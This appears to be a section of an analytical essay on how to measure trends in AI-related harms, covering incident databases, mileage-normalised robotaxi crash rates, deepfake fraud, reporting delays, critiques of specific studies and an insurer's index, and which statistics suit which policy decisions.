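The self-driving calculation uses an actual count of harm. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 matching crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of which damaged property without injuring anyone.

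| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | × 0.58 |

The class is again Mitigating, this time with a weight of 91%.

Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the mileage because nobody had measured it directly. For 2024, they interpolated linearly between running totals published by an industry association, such as 70 million miles by about June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. For 2025, they extrapolated by putting Waymo's own total at about 170 million miles by December and scaling it up to the whole industry. They estimated Waymo's share of the industry by averaging its 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. Using crash reports to estimate mileage share assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which is one of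 the things a crash rate should be used to test.

Still, errors in the 2025 mileage alone would not reverse the trend. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's driverless mileage through the end of 2024 at about 50 million, so the company must have driven roughly 120 million miles in 2025. Even if no other company had driven that year, the rate would be 8.5 crashes per million miles, below 9.4.

The number of crashes is less reliable than it looks, because the reporting rules changed on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report any crash that caused property damage. Now they must report a minor crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or their own vehicle was the one that struck. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency designed these limits to filter out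 many cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. The agency also ended most duplicate reporting, in which two companies reported the same crash.

Waymo (2025) expected the change to reduce the number of reports and concluded that its totals for all crashes before and after the change are not directly comparable. Mengesha and colleagues do not adjust for it. For more than half of 2025 they counted under narrower rules than in 2024, which would make the rate fall even if the cars drove no better.

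To see how much this could matter, suppose that the true crash rate was constant during 2025 and that 60% of the year's miles came after the change, since the fleets were growing.

| Reports removed by the new rules | 2025 rate under the old rules | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | −42% |
| 35% | 6.9 | −27% |
| 50% | 7.8 | −17% |
| 70% | 9.4 | None |

The new rules would have to remove about 70% of reports to explain the whole fall, which is near the top of the plausible range. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. In 528 of them (72%), the automated car wasn't the striking vehicle and the crash seemed too minor for a reasonable person to call the police. Many of these would no longer need a report. But companies must still report any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and a light knock can easily do more than $1,000 of damage to a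 car covered in expensive sensors. The crash rate therefore probably did fall, though perhaps by much less than 42%. If the rules removed half of the reports, the model would give Mitigating a weight of only about 35%, and Unclassifiable would get 54%.

The crash count for 2024 is also uncertain. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then removed events that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving the car. That left 362 crashes for 2024, or about 6.4 per million miles using the same mileage. Of these, 61 were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police, which is about 1.1 per million miles. Either count is reasonable. The first is a third lower than the count Mengesha and colleagues used, and the second is almost nine tenths lower, but they allowed for an error of only about 10%.

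Counting only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment would avoid most of the difficulty, because Waymo expects the new rules not to affect those categories. It would also come closer to measuring what people mean by safety. But these crashes are rarer, so a small company would need years of driving to show a clear trend.

Waymo largely avoids the denominator problem by publishing its driverless mileage by city, but the self-driving car industry as a whole does not, although Santoro describes it as the one area of AI where the problem largely doesn't exist. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reports, saying they are meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. It can still ask for mileage during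 an investigation.

Where good mileage data exist, they also allow a comparison with the drivers the AI replaces. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind people report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. More driverless miles mean more driverless crashes, but possibly fewer crashes overall. Mengesha and colleagues agree that a full analysis would subtract the harm avoided this way. A count of AI incidents can't do this because it doesn't include crashes that were avoided.

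### Harms without a usable denominator

Mengesha and colleagues label three of their five questions Unclassifiable. One is about people American police arrested because facial recognition software had misidentified them. In the AI Incident Database, Mengesha's team found entries describing six such arrests in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024, although they had meant to compare 2024 with 2025. State and local police run most facial recognition searches, and nobody keeps a full inventory of those.

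The share of cities whose police have the software served as a substitute for the number of searches. A survey found the software in 54 of 268 cities in 2020, and projecting from that gives about 25% of cities in 2023 and 27% in 2024. But police searches on one commercial system doubled between 2023 and 2024. If wrongful arrests rose by 50% over that period, they would be up 39% per city with the software but down 25% per search. Exposure rises on either measure, so the problem would be classed as Escalating on the per-city figure and Mitigating on the per-search figure. A law requiring police forces to log their searches would largely solve this, because searches are official acts that can be recorded.

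Deliberate harm is harder to measure because the people who create the exposure want to hide it. For cyberattacks on large financial firms, the right denominator would be every attack, including those that failed or that nobody noticed. The available data come from Verizon's annual reports on security breaches, which draw on investigated cases. In the two years studied, 87% and then 96% of the recorded incidents at large firms were successful breaches. These figures surely overstate how often attacks succeed, because firms usually deal with failed attacks themselves and those attacks never reach Verizon's sources.

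The harm figures conflict too. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the financial sector as a whole rose from 927 to 1,300. In both years most of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size, so the fall among large firms may not be real. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that practically all sophisticated attacks now use AI.

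Deepfake investment scams have both problems. The victim count comes from multiplying complaints to the FBI by an uncertain factor, and nobody knows how many Americans received a fraudulent approach. The number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million, is reliable but hardly changes from year to year. Dividing by it gives victims per internet user, which is a fair measure of how common the harm is but can't show whether scammers are trying more often or succeeding more often. Mengesha and colleagues had the same difficulty with voice-clone fraud, which they could classify only by using a similarly weak denominator.

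They suspect that attempts at deepfake investment fraud are growing faster than losses, which would suggest that people are learning to recognise the scams. But scammers may instead be reaching more people who would never have fallen for them. Suppose that scammers approach 1 million people and 1% lose money, which makes 10,000 victims. AI then makes each approach so cheap that the scammers can contact 10 million people, of whom 0.2% lose money. Harm per attempt has fallen by 80%, but the number of victims has doubled to 20,000. The class would be Mitigating, even though nobody had become better at spotting a scam.

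This can't easily happen with cars, because people don't travel in order to crash. When someone intends the harm, a rise in exposure is part of the attack, and a low success rate may only reflect how little each attempt costs. Analysts of scams should therefore publish attempts per person and victims per person as well as victims per attempt. A survey could supply all three by asking a random sample of people how many suspicious approaches they had received in the past month and whether they had lost money. It would miss approaches that people didn't recognise as scams, but it would count some of the failed attempts, which complaint records almost entirely leave out.

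## How each method distorts trends

Dividing by use removes only one of the things that can move a count. A count without false entries is exposure times base rate times reporting rate (C = E × r × p), and taking logarithms turns its growth into a sum:

**ln(C₂ ÷ C₁) = ln(E₂ ÷ E₁) + ln(r₂ ÷ r₁) + ln(p₂ ÷ p₁)**

On a logarithmic scale, growth in the count equals growth in use, plus growth in harm per use, plus growth in the share of harms that are recorded. In the invented product example, where records rose 3.6-fold, use contributed 1.10, harm per use −0.51 and the recorded share 0.69. Anyone who reads a rising count as rising danger per use assumes that growth in use and growth in the recorded share are both zero or cancel out.

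### What moves a recorded count

Media attention can raise an incident count even as harm falls. Cruise, the robotaxi company, stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collision reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But Abraham and colleagues found slightly more self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, and attributed the increase to a spike in media coverage. The increase was small enough to be due to chance, but the database did not show the drop seen in the DMV reports.

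Counts can also fall because a harm is no longer news. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* says that the database collects "public incidents", which are notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. The first deepfake scam of its kind meets that test more easily than the thousandth. If a harm grows by 50% while the share that journalists cover halves, the count falls by 25%. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an article in TIME, reported that entries about AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. There may have been less of both, or editors and reporters may have found them less interesting. In the same article, Atherton, the database's editor, warned against letting present harms become "part of the background noise".

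A wider definition raises the count at once. In the set of 100 entries that annotators sorted into 41 harms, 15 near misses and 44 unclear cases, counting near misses as well as clear harms would raise the total by 37%. Limits on editors' working hours can hide a rise in incidents. If a team can process 30 incidents a month and receives 40, then 60, then 90, its count stays at 30. When it recruits a second team, the count doubles in a month, even if the number of incidents occurring hasn't changed.

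Single entries with enormous numbers of victims can also distort trends. Mengesha and colleagues found two chatbot self-harm entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Entries about an individual rose threefold, from two to six, while estimated harms rose at least 5,000-fold, almost entirely because of two entries.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could likewise distort the figures for deepfakes. After an update in late December 2025, people used it to sexualise images of real women and children, and Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. If a database recorded the episode as one incident, it would have the same weight as one cloned voice. Counting each image instead would add about 160,000 a day at that rate, which would hide every other deepfake trend. Analysts can at least publish the trend with and without their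 largest entries.

### Reporting delay

Late entries make the most recent period seem to have fewer incidents than it did. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts the AI Incident Database's annual totals and notes that the database keeps updating past years. The chart uses figures retrieved on 8 April 2025, so late entries had about three months after the end of 2024 to reach that year's total, compared with more than two years for 2022.

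Suppose 70% of a year's entries have been added by the following April, 90% by the April after that, and all of them a year later. If every year eventually gets 100 entries, a chart drawn in April shows 100, 90 and 70 for the last three years, even though the final totals don't change. If the final totals grow by 50% a year, from 100 to 150 to 225, the chart shows 100, 135 and 158, so growth in the last year appears to be only 17%.

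Epidemiologists correct for this with *nowcasting*, which scales up recent figures by the share of reports that should have arrived so far:

**corrected count = entries so far ÷ share that normally arrives in that time**

If a month has four entries so far and 80% of a month's entries have normally arrived by this point, the corrected count is five. In a NIST workshop talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) urged people in the field to build such measures.

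Abraham and colleagues measured how long incidents took to appear in the data. The mean delay was 170 days for self-driving car incidents. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the mean was 17 days and the median one day, and 97.7% appeared within four months. To correct for the delay, they scaled up the deepfake counts for the last four months, multiplying the final month's count by as much as five. At that factor, two recorded incidents become 10 and three become 15, so one journalist's choice of story can look like a surge.

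The correction also depends on an accurate estimate of the reporting delay. Abraham and colleagues measured the time from the incident to the report. If that means the report's publication date, as it does in the AI Incident Database's own chart of delays, the measured delay leaves out the months or years before an editor adds the case. Delays measured on recent incidents are also too short, because an incident from August 2025 that takes two years to surface can't be in data collected that October. Finally, the correction covers only the last six months, but the curve they fitted for self-driving cars implies that about 18% of reports arrive more than six months after the incident, if its parameters are in days.

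### Published claims about growth

Booth, citing the AI Incident Database, wrote that reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. If that means 50% in each of the two years, the 2024 total was 2.25 times the 2022 total. The table shows what this could mean for harm if AI use tripled over the same period.

| Reporting rate | Total harm | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | × 4.5 | × 1.5 |
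| Unchanged | × 2.25 | × 0.75 |
| × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 0.5 |
| × 2.25 | Unchanged | × 0.33 |

The published figure is consistent with every row of the table. Atherton told Booth that the rise is partly due to closer media scrutiny. That favours the lower rows, but nobody has measured how much of the rise comes from scrutiny.

Booth also reported that the first ten months of 2025 had more recorded incidents than all of 2024, which implies a monthly rate at least 20% higher. Late entries will probably add more to 2025 than to 2024, so it is fairly safe to say that recorded incidents increased.

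The largest increase was in malicious uses such as scams and disinformation, which rose eightfold from 2022. Better reporting alone could explain an eightfold rise only if fewer than one harm in eight reached the database in 2022, since the reporting rate can't exceed 100%. That is possible for scams, because the database has only ever held a tiny fraction of them, though it wouldn't be for something as widely reported as fatal robotaxi crashes.

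A category's share of incidents can fall even as its count rises. For example, if malicious incidents rise from 20 to 160 and all others from 80 to 120, the others fall from 80% of the total to 43%, although their number grows by half. MIT reports that the proportion of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose. That shift alone doesn't show that AI systems became more reliable.

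### How estimates drift

An estimate of harm per use replaces two unknown growth rates with assumed ones, and its error is the sum of the two mistakes. In logarithms:

**estimated growth in r − true growth in r = (true − assumed growth in p) + (true − assumed growth in E)**

If use triples but the analyst's measure of use only doubles, harm per use will look 50% higher than it is. If the share of harms reported also doubles and the analyst assumes it stayed the same, the estimate will be three times the true figure.

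A constant multiplier copies the trend in the count, but updating the multiplier can also distort the trend. Suppose a database records 100 incidents every year. A survey finds that the database captures 5% of harms, so analysts publish a total of 2,000. Four years later, a new survey finds that it captures 10%, and the published total drops to 1,000. Harm may have halved early in that period, late in it or gradually, and without a survey in between, the analysts have to guess which.

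Capture-recapture creates a false trend if the similarity between the lists changes over time. If two databases start using the same news service, for example, their overlap grows and the estimate falls, even if the number of incidents hasn't changed.

Improving a detector can also create a false trend. In the earlier example of a chatbot company looking for suicidal users, 0.15% of users were true cases and the detector flagged 0.235%. If the company halves the rate of false flags, the flagged share falls to 0.185% even if the true share stays the same. On a chart of the raw figures, this 21% drop would look like an improvement in users' safety. The company could avoid this by running the old and new detectors on the same conversations for a while and publishing both results.

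### Self-driving cars: a test against mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for delay, use and attention together, then tested the approach where better data existed. They don't claim to estimate the hidden total. Instead, they sort each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemics:

- No Evidenced Occurrence
- Rare Occurrence
- Rapid Expansion and Unmitigated
- Endemic and Unmitigated
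- Endemic and Mitigated
- Rare and Mitigated

A month without incidents falls into the first phase. For other months, the phase depends on how far the level is from the long-run average and whether it has been rising over three months. Each phase is meant to prompt a different response, from watching for early signs to audits and mandatory reporting.

The AI Incident Database listed 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Abraham and colleagues benchmarked its data from January 2019 onward against California's collision reports, which companies must send to the DMV within ten days.

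| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Best correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199 |
| Months placed in the same phase | 15.3% (9.7% expected by chance) |
| Kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) | 0.062 |
| The DMV's turning points that also appear in the database | 2 of 5 |

Neither correlation was statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the database alone can't recover the phases that the mandatory data show. The abstract of their later conference version repeats the kappa of 0.062.

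The result is a good reason not to read the database's monthly totals as crash statistics. It is weaker evidence that the database misses trends in serious harm, because the two sources record different events. The DMV receives reports of collisions as minor as a scraped bumper, while journalists write about serious ones, such as a pedestrian being dragged. Some of the 75 incidents took place outside California, and some weren't crashes of self-driving cars, such as an incident involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software. A fairer test would compare injury crashes in California with the database's entries about crashes there.

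The monthly numbers are also very small. The database averages about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, so chance alone moves the count between zero, one and two. Even if journalists covered a constant share of collisions, and the monthly number of collisions typically varied by half its average, the expected correlation would be only about 0.36. For an observed correlation of 0.123 over 74 months, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.34. The test therefore only just excludes a database that covers a constant share of collisions, and it can't exclude one that follows them moderately well.

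Months without incidents lower the agreement on phases. The database had no incidents in 46 months, which put those months in the first phase. The DMV data had no months in that phase, so the sources could not agree on any of the 46. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, or 33%, compared with roughly 21% expected by chance. That is still poor, but better than the 15% agreement across all 85 months.

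Those months add up to 85, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months. A single typing error can't explain the difference, because 13 out of 85 is 15.3%, and no whole number out of 74 gives that percentage. The phase comparison probably covered a different period from the one stated. Correcting the error is unlikely to turn a kappa of 0.062 into strong agreement, but someone should rerun the comparison before anyone relies on the exact value.

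The database and the DMV data share two turning points, February 2021 and November 2024. The database's other turning point was October 2022, and the DMV's others were April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. Every one of these dates falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software tested only every fifth month. That leaves 14 possible dates. Three picked at random would match at least two of the DMV's five about 27% of the time, so the two matches are poor evidence either way.

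Abraham and colleagues say that a phase should depend on a rate, but they had mileage data only from December 2020 to November 2024, so they compared the phases of two raw counts. More driving could therefore raise even the benchmark, the DMV's count, while the cars became safer.

### Which mileage, and which model

For the four years with mileage data, Abraham and colleagues divided the number of incidents in the database by the miles driven in California. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, from an average of 1.67. That would be a large fall over four years, but a trend at least this strong would appear 27% of the time by chance.

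The Californian mileage probably makes the fall look too small. It totals 23.4 million miles over the whole period and peaks in August 2023, just before Cruise stopped. Mengesha and colleagues put the whole industry's mileage at 57 million for 2024 alone. Because the incidents come from several states, the right denominator was probably still growing when the Californian mileage had begun to shrink. Even in the best-measured area of AI, an easily available measure of use can fall while actual use rises.

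The paper also fits two regressions to the raw count over the same 128 months. An ordinary linear regression shows a rise of 0.006 incidents a month, which the paper calls flat because a trend this strong would appear by chance 77.5% of the time. A *negative binomial regression*, designed for counts that vary more than pure chance would predict, shows a rise of 43.6% every 37 months, and a trend that strong would appear by chance only 0.7% of the time.

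The two models give about the same slope. A rise of 0.006 a month adds up to 0.22 over 37 months, which is more than a third of the monthly average. The published variance implies a standard error of about 0.002 for the linear slope, so the slope is about three times its standard error and clearly significant. The 77.5% is probably a mistake, or belongs to a shorter period. The count most likely rose, and the description of it as flat would have misled anyone who read only that part of the paper.

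Because the statistics are weak, Abraham and colleagues propose asking experts. As a demonstration, they read the database's reports, set aside Tesla's cars because a human supervises them, and picked out three events that changed the level of risk: Waymo's first Californian incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They think the last two match important turning points that the software found in the DMV data, in December 2021 and August 2023.

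This is a sensible way to find out why a count moved, but it is a weak test, because the people doing the reading had already seen the DMV data and knew what had happened to Cruise. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in risk come from miles driven. That assumption sets the growth in r to zero or below before anyone looks at the evidence. It would be a much better test if an independent panel that had seen only the database did the reading.

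### Deepfakes: a break before the surge

No authority collects mandatory reports of deepfakes, and nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025. As a measure of use, they took the stars that people had given to eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. A star works much like a bookmark. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months, on the assumption that old tools fall out of use. To allow for attention, they added Google searches for "deepfake", and fitted this model:

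**ln(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches + ln(use)**

Here, t is time, and the b's are numbers that the model estimates. The paper defines each month's "excess risk" as the logarithm of the actual number of incidents minus the logarithm of the expected number, and uses software to find lasting shifts in it.

The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but excess risk rose in March 2022 and stayed elevated for 43 months. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the danger had changed about a year before the raw count showed it, and that deepfake harm had become endemic without passing through an outbreak.

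The model can't support that conclusion. Its formula already includes a curve over time, so the excess measures only how far each month lies from that curve. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ would absorb a steady rise in danger, so a flat excess after March 2022 doesn't mean that the danger had levelled off.

The correction for attention is uncertain as well. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% fewer to more than four times as many. People may also search for deepfakes more when deepfakes do more harm, in which case the correction removes part of the real trend.

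GitHub stars are an imperfect measure of use, because people can star a project without running it, and those who made sexualised images with Grok didn't need GitHub. If use moves to commercial apps, stars will grow more slowly than use, and deepfakes will look more dangerous per use than they are. The opposite error occurs if people star tools they don't use.

The date of the break also depends on the settings. When Abraham and colleagues halved the stars' weight every six or 12 months, the main break moved to February 2022. A separate run that kept the original 24-month interval put it in September 2021. When they divided the data into five periods instead of three, the period with the highest excess risk began in January 2023, at the same time as the raw surge. The dates in the main analysis again fall on five-month steps, so March 2022 is approximate.

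The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But its appendix describes Roop as the tool that set off the viral explosion of 2023, which came too late to explain the break.

The settings change the verdict on the present too. These are the labels for February to September 2025:

| Analysis | Phase |
|---|---|
| Three periods, simplified phases | Endemic Unmitigated |
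| Three periods, all six phases | Endemic Mitigated |
| Five periods, all six phases | Rare Mitigated |

The last label covers a period with 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the data. It counts as "rare" because the measure of use had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues prefer the first label, arguing that nobody has shown that any intervention reduced deepfake risk at a structural level. That is a reasonable policy judgement rather than a result from the software. Under every setting, recorded deepfake incidents moved from a low level to a high one at some point between late 2021 and early 2023.

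The paper's findings about particular policies rest on very little data. It reports that risk fell sharply after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020, and presents this as evidence that action by platforms can work. The comparison covers the three months before the update and the three months after. The database was recording 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so each window would contain about one incident. The same method shows risk rising sharply after Facebook launched a competition to detect deepfakes, and one or two cases could account for that as well.

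Forecasts differ even more. Three standard models, fitted to the same series, predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month over the following year. The first assumes that the peak has passed, the second that the level has settled and the third that growth will continue. The average of the three forecasts, 9.3, combines these assumptions, and the data don't support it any better than they support each forecast.

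### How a blog post became a study

Deepfake fraud also shows how quickly people can move from counting recorded incidents to making claims about the hidden total. In a roundup of incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, Atherton wrote on the AI Incident Database's blog that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

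Abraham and colleagues, who tell the story, see it as a sign of how much the public wants such statements, and of the responsibility that comes with making them. An editor who reads hundreds of cases can see that scammers reuse the same methods. But "industrial scale" is a claim about the total amount of fraud, and a collection of news stories can't establish that, however well summarised. The claim may still be true, and the FBI's complaint figures, despite their faults, are better evidence for it.

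### An incident index for insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report on how insurers could cover AI agents, makes the opposite claim, that AI is quickly getting safer per use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose business is insuring AI, calculated that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80% over the period.

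The incident index averages four series: generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's figures on harmful content, Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and child abuse material, and lawsuits about generative AI. The usage index averages users of Gemini and ChatGPT, ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and businesses' spending on access to AI models, which has double weight. Each series is set to 1 in 2023 where data exist.

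To check the result, the company removed each series in turn, then every pair. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose steeply in the other, which left only the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic in the incident index. The report attributes the rise to gaps in the 2023 data, which is probably right. But removing one or two series at a time can't reveal an error that several of them share, and comparisons between single series give very different answers.

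| Comparison | Incidents | Use | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full index, 2023–2025 | × 3.8 | × 19 | 20% |
| AI Incident Database and business spending, 2023–2025 | about × 2 | × 25 | 9% |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | about × 3 | × 25 | 12% |
| OpenAI moderation and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | × 5.1 | × 5.8 | 88% |

The last row is the only one in which both figures come from the same company, OpenAI. It shows a fall of 12% in a year, while the full index fell by an average of more than half each year. OpenAI's figures rise when it spends more on detection, so the true fall may be larger than 12%. Still, a reader who saw only that row would probably not conclude that AI was becoming dramatically safer.

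Data cleaning choices can also change a trend. In 2024 OpenAI removed many shared chat links after changing its product policy, and the analysts excluded these removals. They made up more than 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Including them would make the 2024 figure at least five times as large and could turn growth in that series into a decline. Excluding them seems right, since they reflected the policy change.

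The report describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Growing interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy, so a growing share goes unreported. According to the report, the second effect probably "heavily dominates", but it cites only Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues, and neither source settles the matter. Abraham and colleagues' estimate of the effect of attention is positive, though very uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues give good reasons to think that most harms never reach a database, but not that the reporting rate is falling.

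It is still plausible that the reporting rate is falling. Business spending on AI models grew about 25-fold in two years, and a small group of contributors and editors could hardly have kept up with similar growth in incidents. If the reporting rate is falling, the count understates the growth in harm, and the index exaggerates the improvement in safety. For the database series alone, a 91% fall in the reporting rate would explain the whole decline relative to spending. The report's view of under-reporting therefore weakens its evidence that safety has improved, at least for this series.

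The analysts acknowledge most of the index's faults, such as having only three annual data points and mixing actual harms with harms that companies prevented. They say the conclusion suggests a direction but isn't definitive. They also note that the largest losses seem to be growing, from an invented airline refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss rose sixfold, an insurer would pay out 20% more for the same amount of use.

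## Which figure suits which policy decision

A regulator deciding whether to recall a product and a finance ministry dividing up a safety budget need different figures on AI incidents. The regulator may be able to act on one well-documented case, but the ministry needs to know the total harm each problem causes, including unreported harm.

### When one case is enough

A single confirmed case shows that a new kind of harm is possible. For example, in November 2025 the *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed one human infection with a flu virus that normally circulates in pigs, alongside an estimate that flu had already made at least 650,000 Americans ill that season. One case would be unnoticeable in that estimate, but it may be the first sign of a new outbreak.

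Estimates are little help in finding new kinds of harm, because an analyst has to name a harm before estimating it. Mengesha and colleagues say that their method will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm. Open-ended reports can, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts this among their main benefits, since regulators don't have to specify in advance what they are looking for. Near misses and unproven allegations are useful too, because a false alarm only takes up an investigator's time. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used system for doing so.

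Investigating or recalling a product also starts from individual cases, but requires much more detail about each. Investigators need to know what the user asked, what the system did, which permissions it had and who had approved recent changes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent board to investigate significant AI incidents, as boards already do in transport. One case can reveal a fault in the whole product, since every copy of a model has the same weights. It is harder to decide from one case whether to withdraw the product. If the fault appears once in a billion uses and does little damage, a recall may do more harm than good, so the regulator also needs a rough idea of the rate.

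### When the decision needs a rate or a total

Lawmakers need both kinds of figure to set a reporting duty. A serious case can show that the duty is needed, and an estimate of the total can show how many reports it would produce. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Officials can read such reports one by one if there are a few hundred a year. But the estimate of 4 million bad chatbot responses to suicidal or self-harming Americans in 2025 is about 11,000 a day. Even if that is ten times too high, no office could investigate each one. For a harm this common, the law should require companies to measure and publish a rate, and reserve individual reports for deaths and serious injuries. The law also has to settle whether repeats of the same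 failure count as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues leave open, because a regulator could receive one report or thousands depending on the answer.

Dividing a budget between harms requires an estimate of each harm's true total, how much of it the money could prevent, and how much damage each case does. Suppose a database holds 80 cases of harm A and 20 of harm B, but records half of all A cases and only 1% of B cases. The true totals are 160 and 2,000. If the whole budget could prevent either a quarter of A (40 cases) or 5% of B (100 cases), and each case does equal damage, the money should go to B, even though A has four times as many records. If each case of A does five times as much damage as a case of B, the money should go to A.

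To judge whether a rule worked, analysts need a rate measured the same way before and after. Recorded counts are often not comparable because the rule, or the guidance that comes with it, changes what people record. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified when police in England and Wales should treat a violent shop theft as a robbery. According to the Office for National Statistics, recorded robberies of business property then rose by 67% in the year to June 2026. That pushed total robbery up by 10%, even though robbery of personal property fell by 7%. Anyone who judged an anti-robbery policy by the total would probably have concluded that it had failed.

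The British government has chosen a survey measure to track its aim of halving violence against women and girls in a decade. The measure combines domestic abuse, sexual victimisation and stalking, and 12.8% of women had experienced at least one of these in the year to March 2026. But changes to a survey can also break a trend. The share of people reporting domestic abuse rose from 7.8% to 9.6% in a year, and ONS thinks changes to the questionnaire probably affected the size of the rise. Evaluators can reduce this problem by settling the questions before a rule starts, or by asking some people the old questions and others the new ones for a year.

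Insurance prices depend on how often policyholders claim and how much each claim costs. If one policy in 500 leads to a claim each year and the average claim is $200,000, the insurer has to charge $400 per policy to cover its losses, before expenses. The insurer therefore needs a rate of claims rather than of harms, because a harm for which nobody claims costs it nothing. Once an insurer has a few years of its own claims, they will usually be a better guide than an estimate of the hidden total. The insurer still needs outside estimates for new products with no history, and for harms that a court ruling could turn into claims.

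### Two measures of crime

Statisticians in England and Wales publish a confirmed count and an estimate of crime side by side. Police forces count offences that somebody reported and an officer recorded. For the Crime Survey, interviewers ask people aged 16 and over in private households about crimes they experienced in the past 12 months, whether or not they told the police. These are the ONS figures for the year to June 2026:

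| Crime | Survey estimate | Recorded offences | Preferred for trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4.5 million | 348,944 reported directly to the national fraud service | Survey |
| Theft | 2.7 million | 1.6 million | Survey |
| Violence | 939,000 | 1.34 million | Survey |
| Robbery | 54,000 | 88,282 | Police |
| Homicide | Not covered | 512 | Police |

ONS prefers the survey for common crimes because changes in reporting and recording don't affect it. It prefers police records for rare and serious crimes, partly because a survey finds too few victims. For example, the survey's robbery estimate is based on so few people that it varies widely from year to year.

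For violence, the police count is higher than the survey estimate, partly because it includes crimes against children. The survey also undercounts violence. Statisticians cap the number of repeat incidents they count for each victim so that a few people's answers don't dominate the trend. In a 2024 comparison of the two sources, ONS put violent incidents at 1.1 million with the cap and 2.0 million without it, though the second figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.0 million. People are also reluctant to tell an interviewer about violence at home. About 72,000 did so in the year to March 2023, compared with 491,000 who disclosed it when they could answer in private. The capped figure suits someone following the trend, but someone using it to decide how many refuge places to fund would miss much of the violence against the people attacked most often.

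Recorded crime and the survey estimate had both been falling since 2003, but from 2015 to 2019 recorded crime rose while the survey estimate generally kept falling. Ashmore reported in *Police recorded crime rises 13%* that recorded violence had gone up by 19% in the year to June 2017, while the survey suggested that crime overall was falling. ONS said that better recording explained part of the increase but some of it was real.

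Audits later supported much of that explanation. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, checks whether officers record the crimes reported to them. Its *How effectively do the police record crime?* puts the share recorded at 80.5% in 2014 and 94.8% in 2023–25. For violent crime, the share rose from 66.9% to 93.6%, which would raise the recorded count by 40% even if victims reported the same number of crimes. When ONS removed violence from both series, the trends looked similar.

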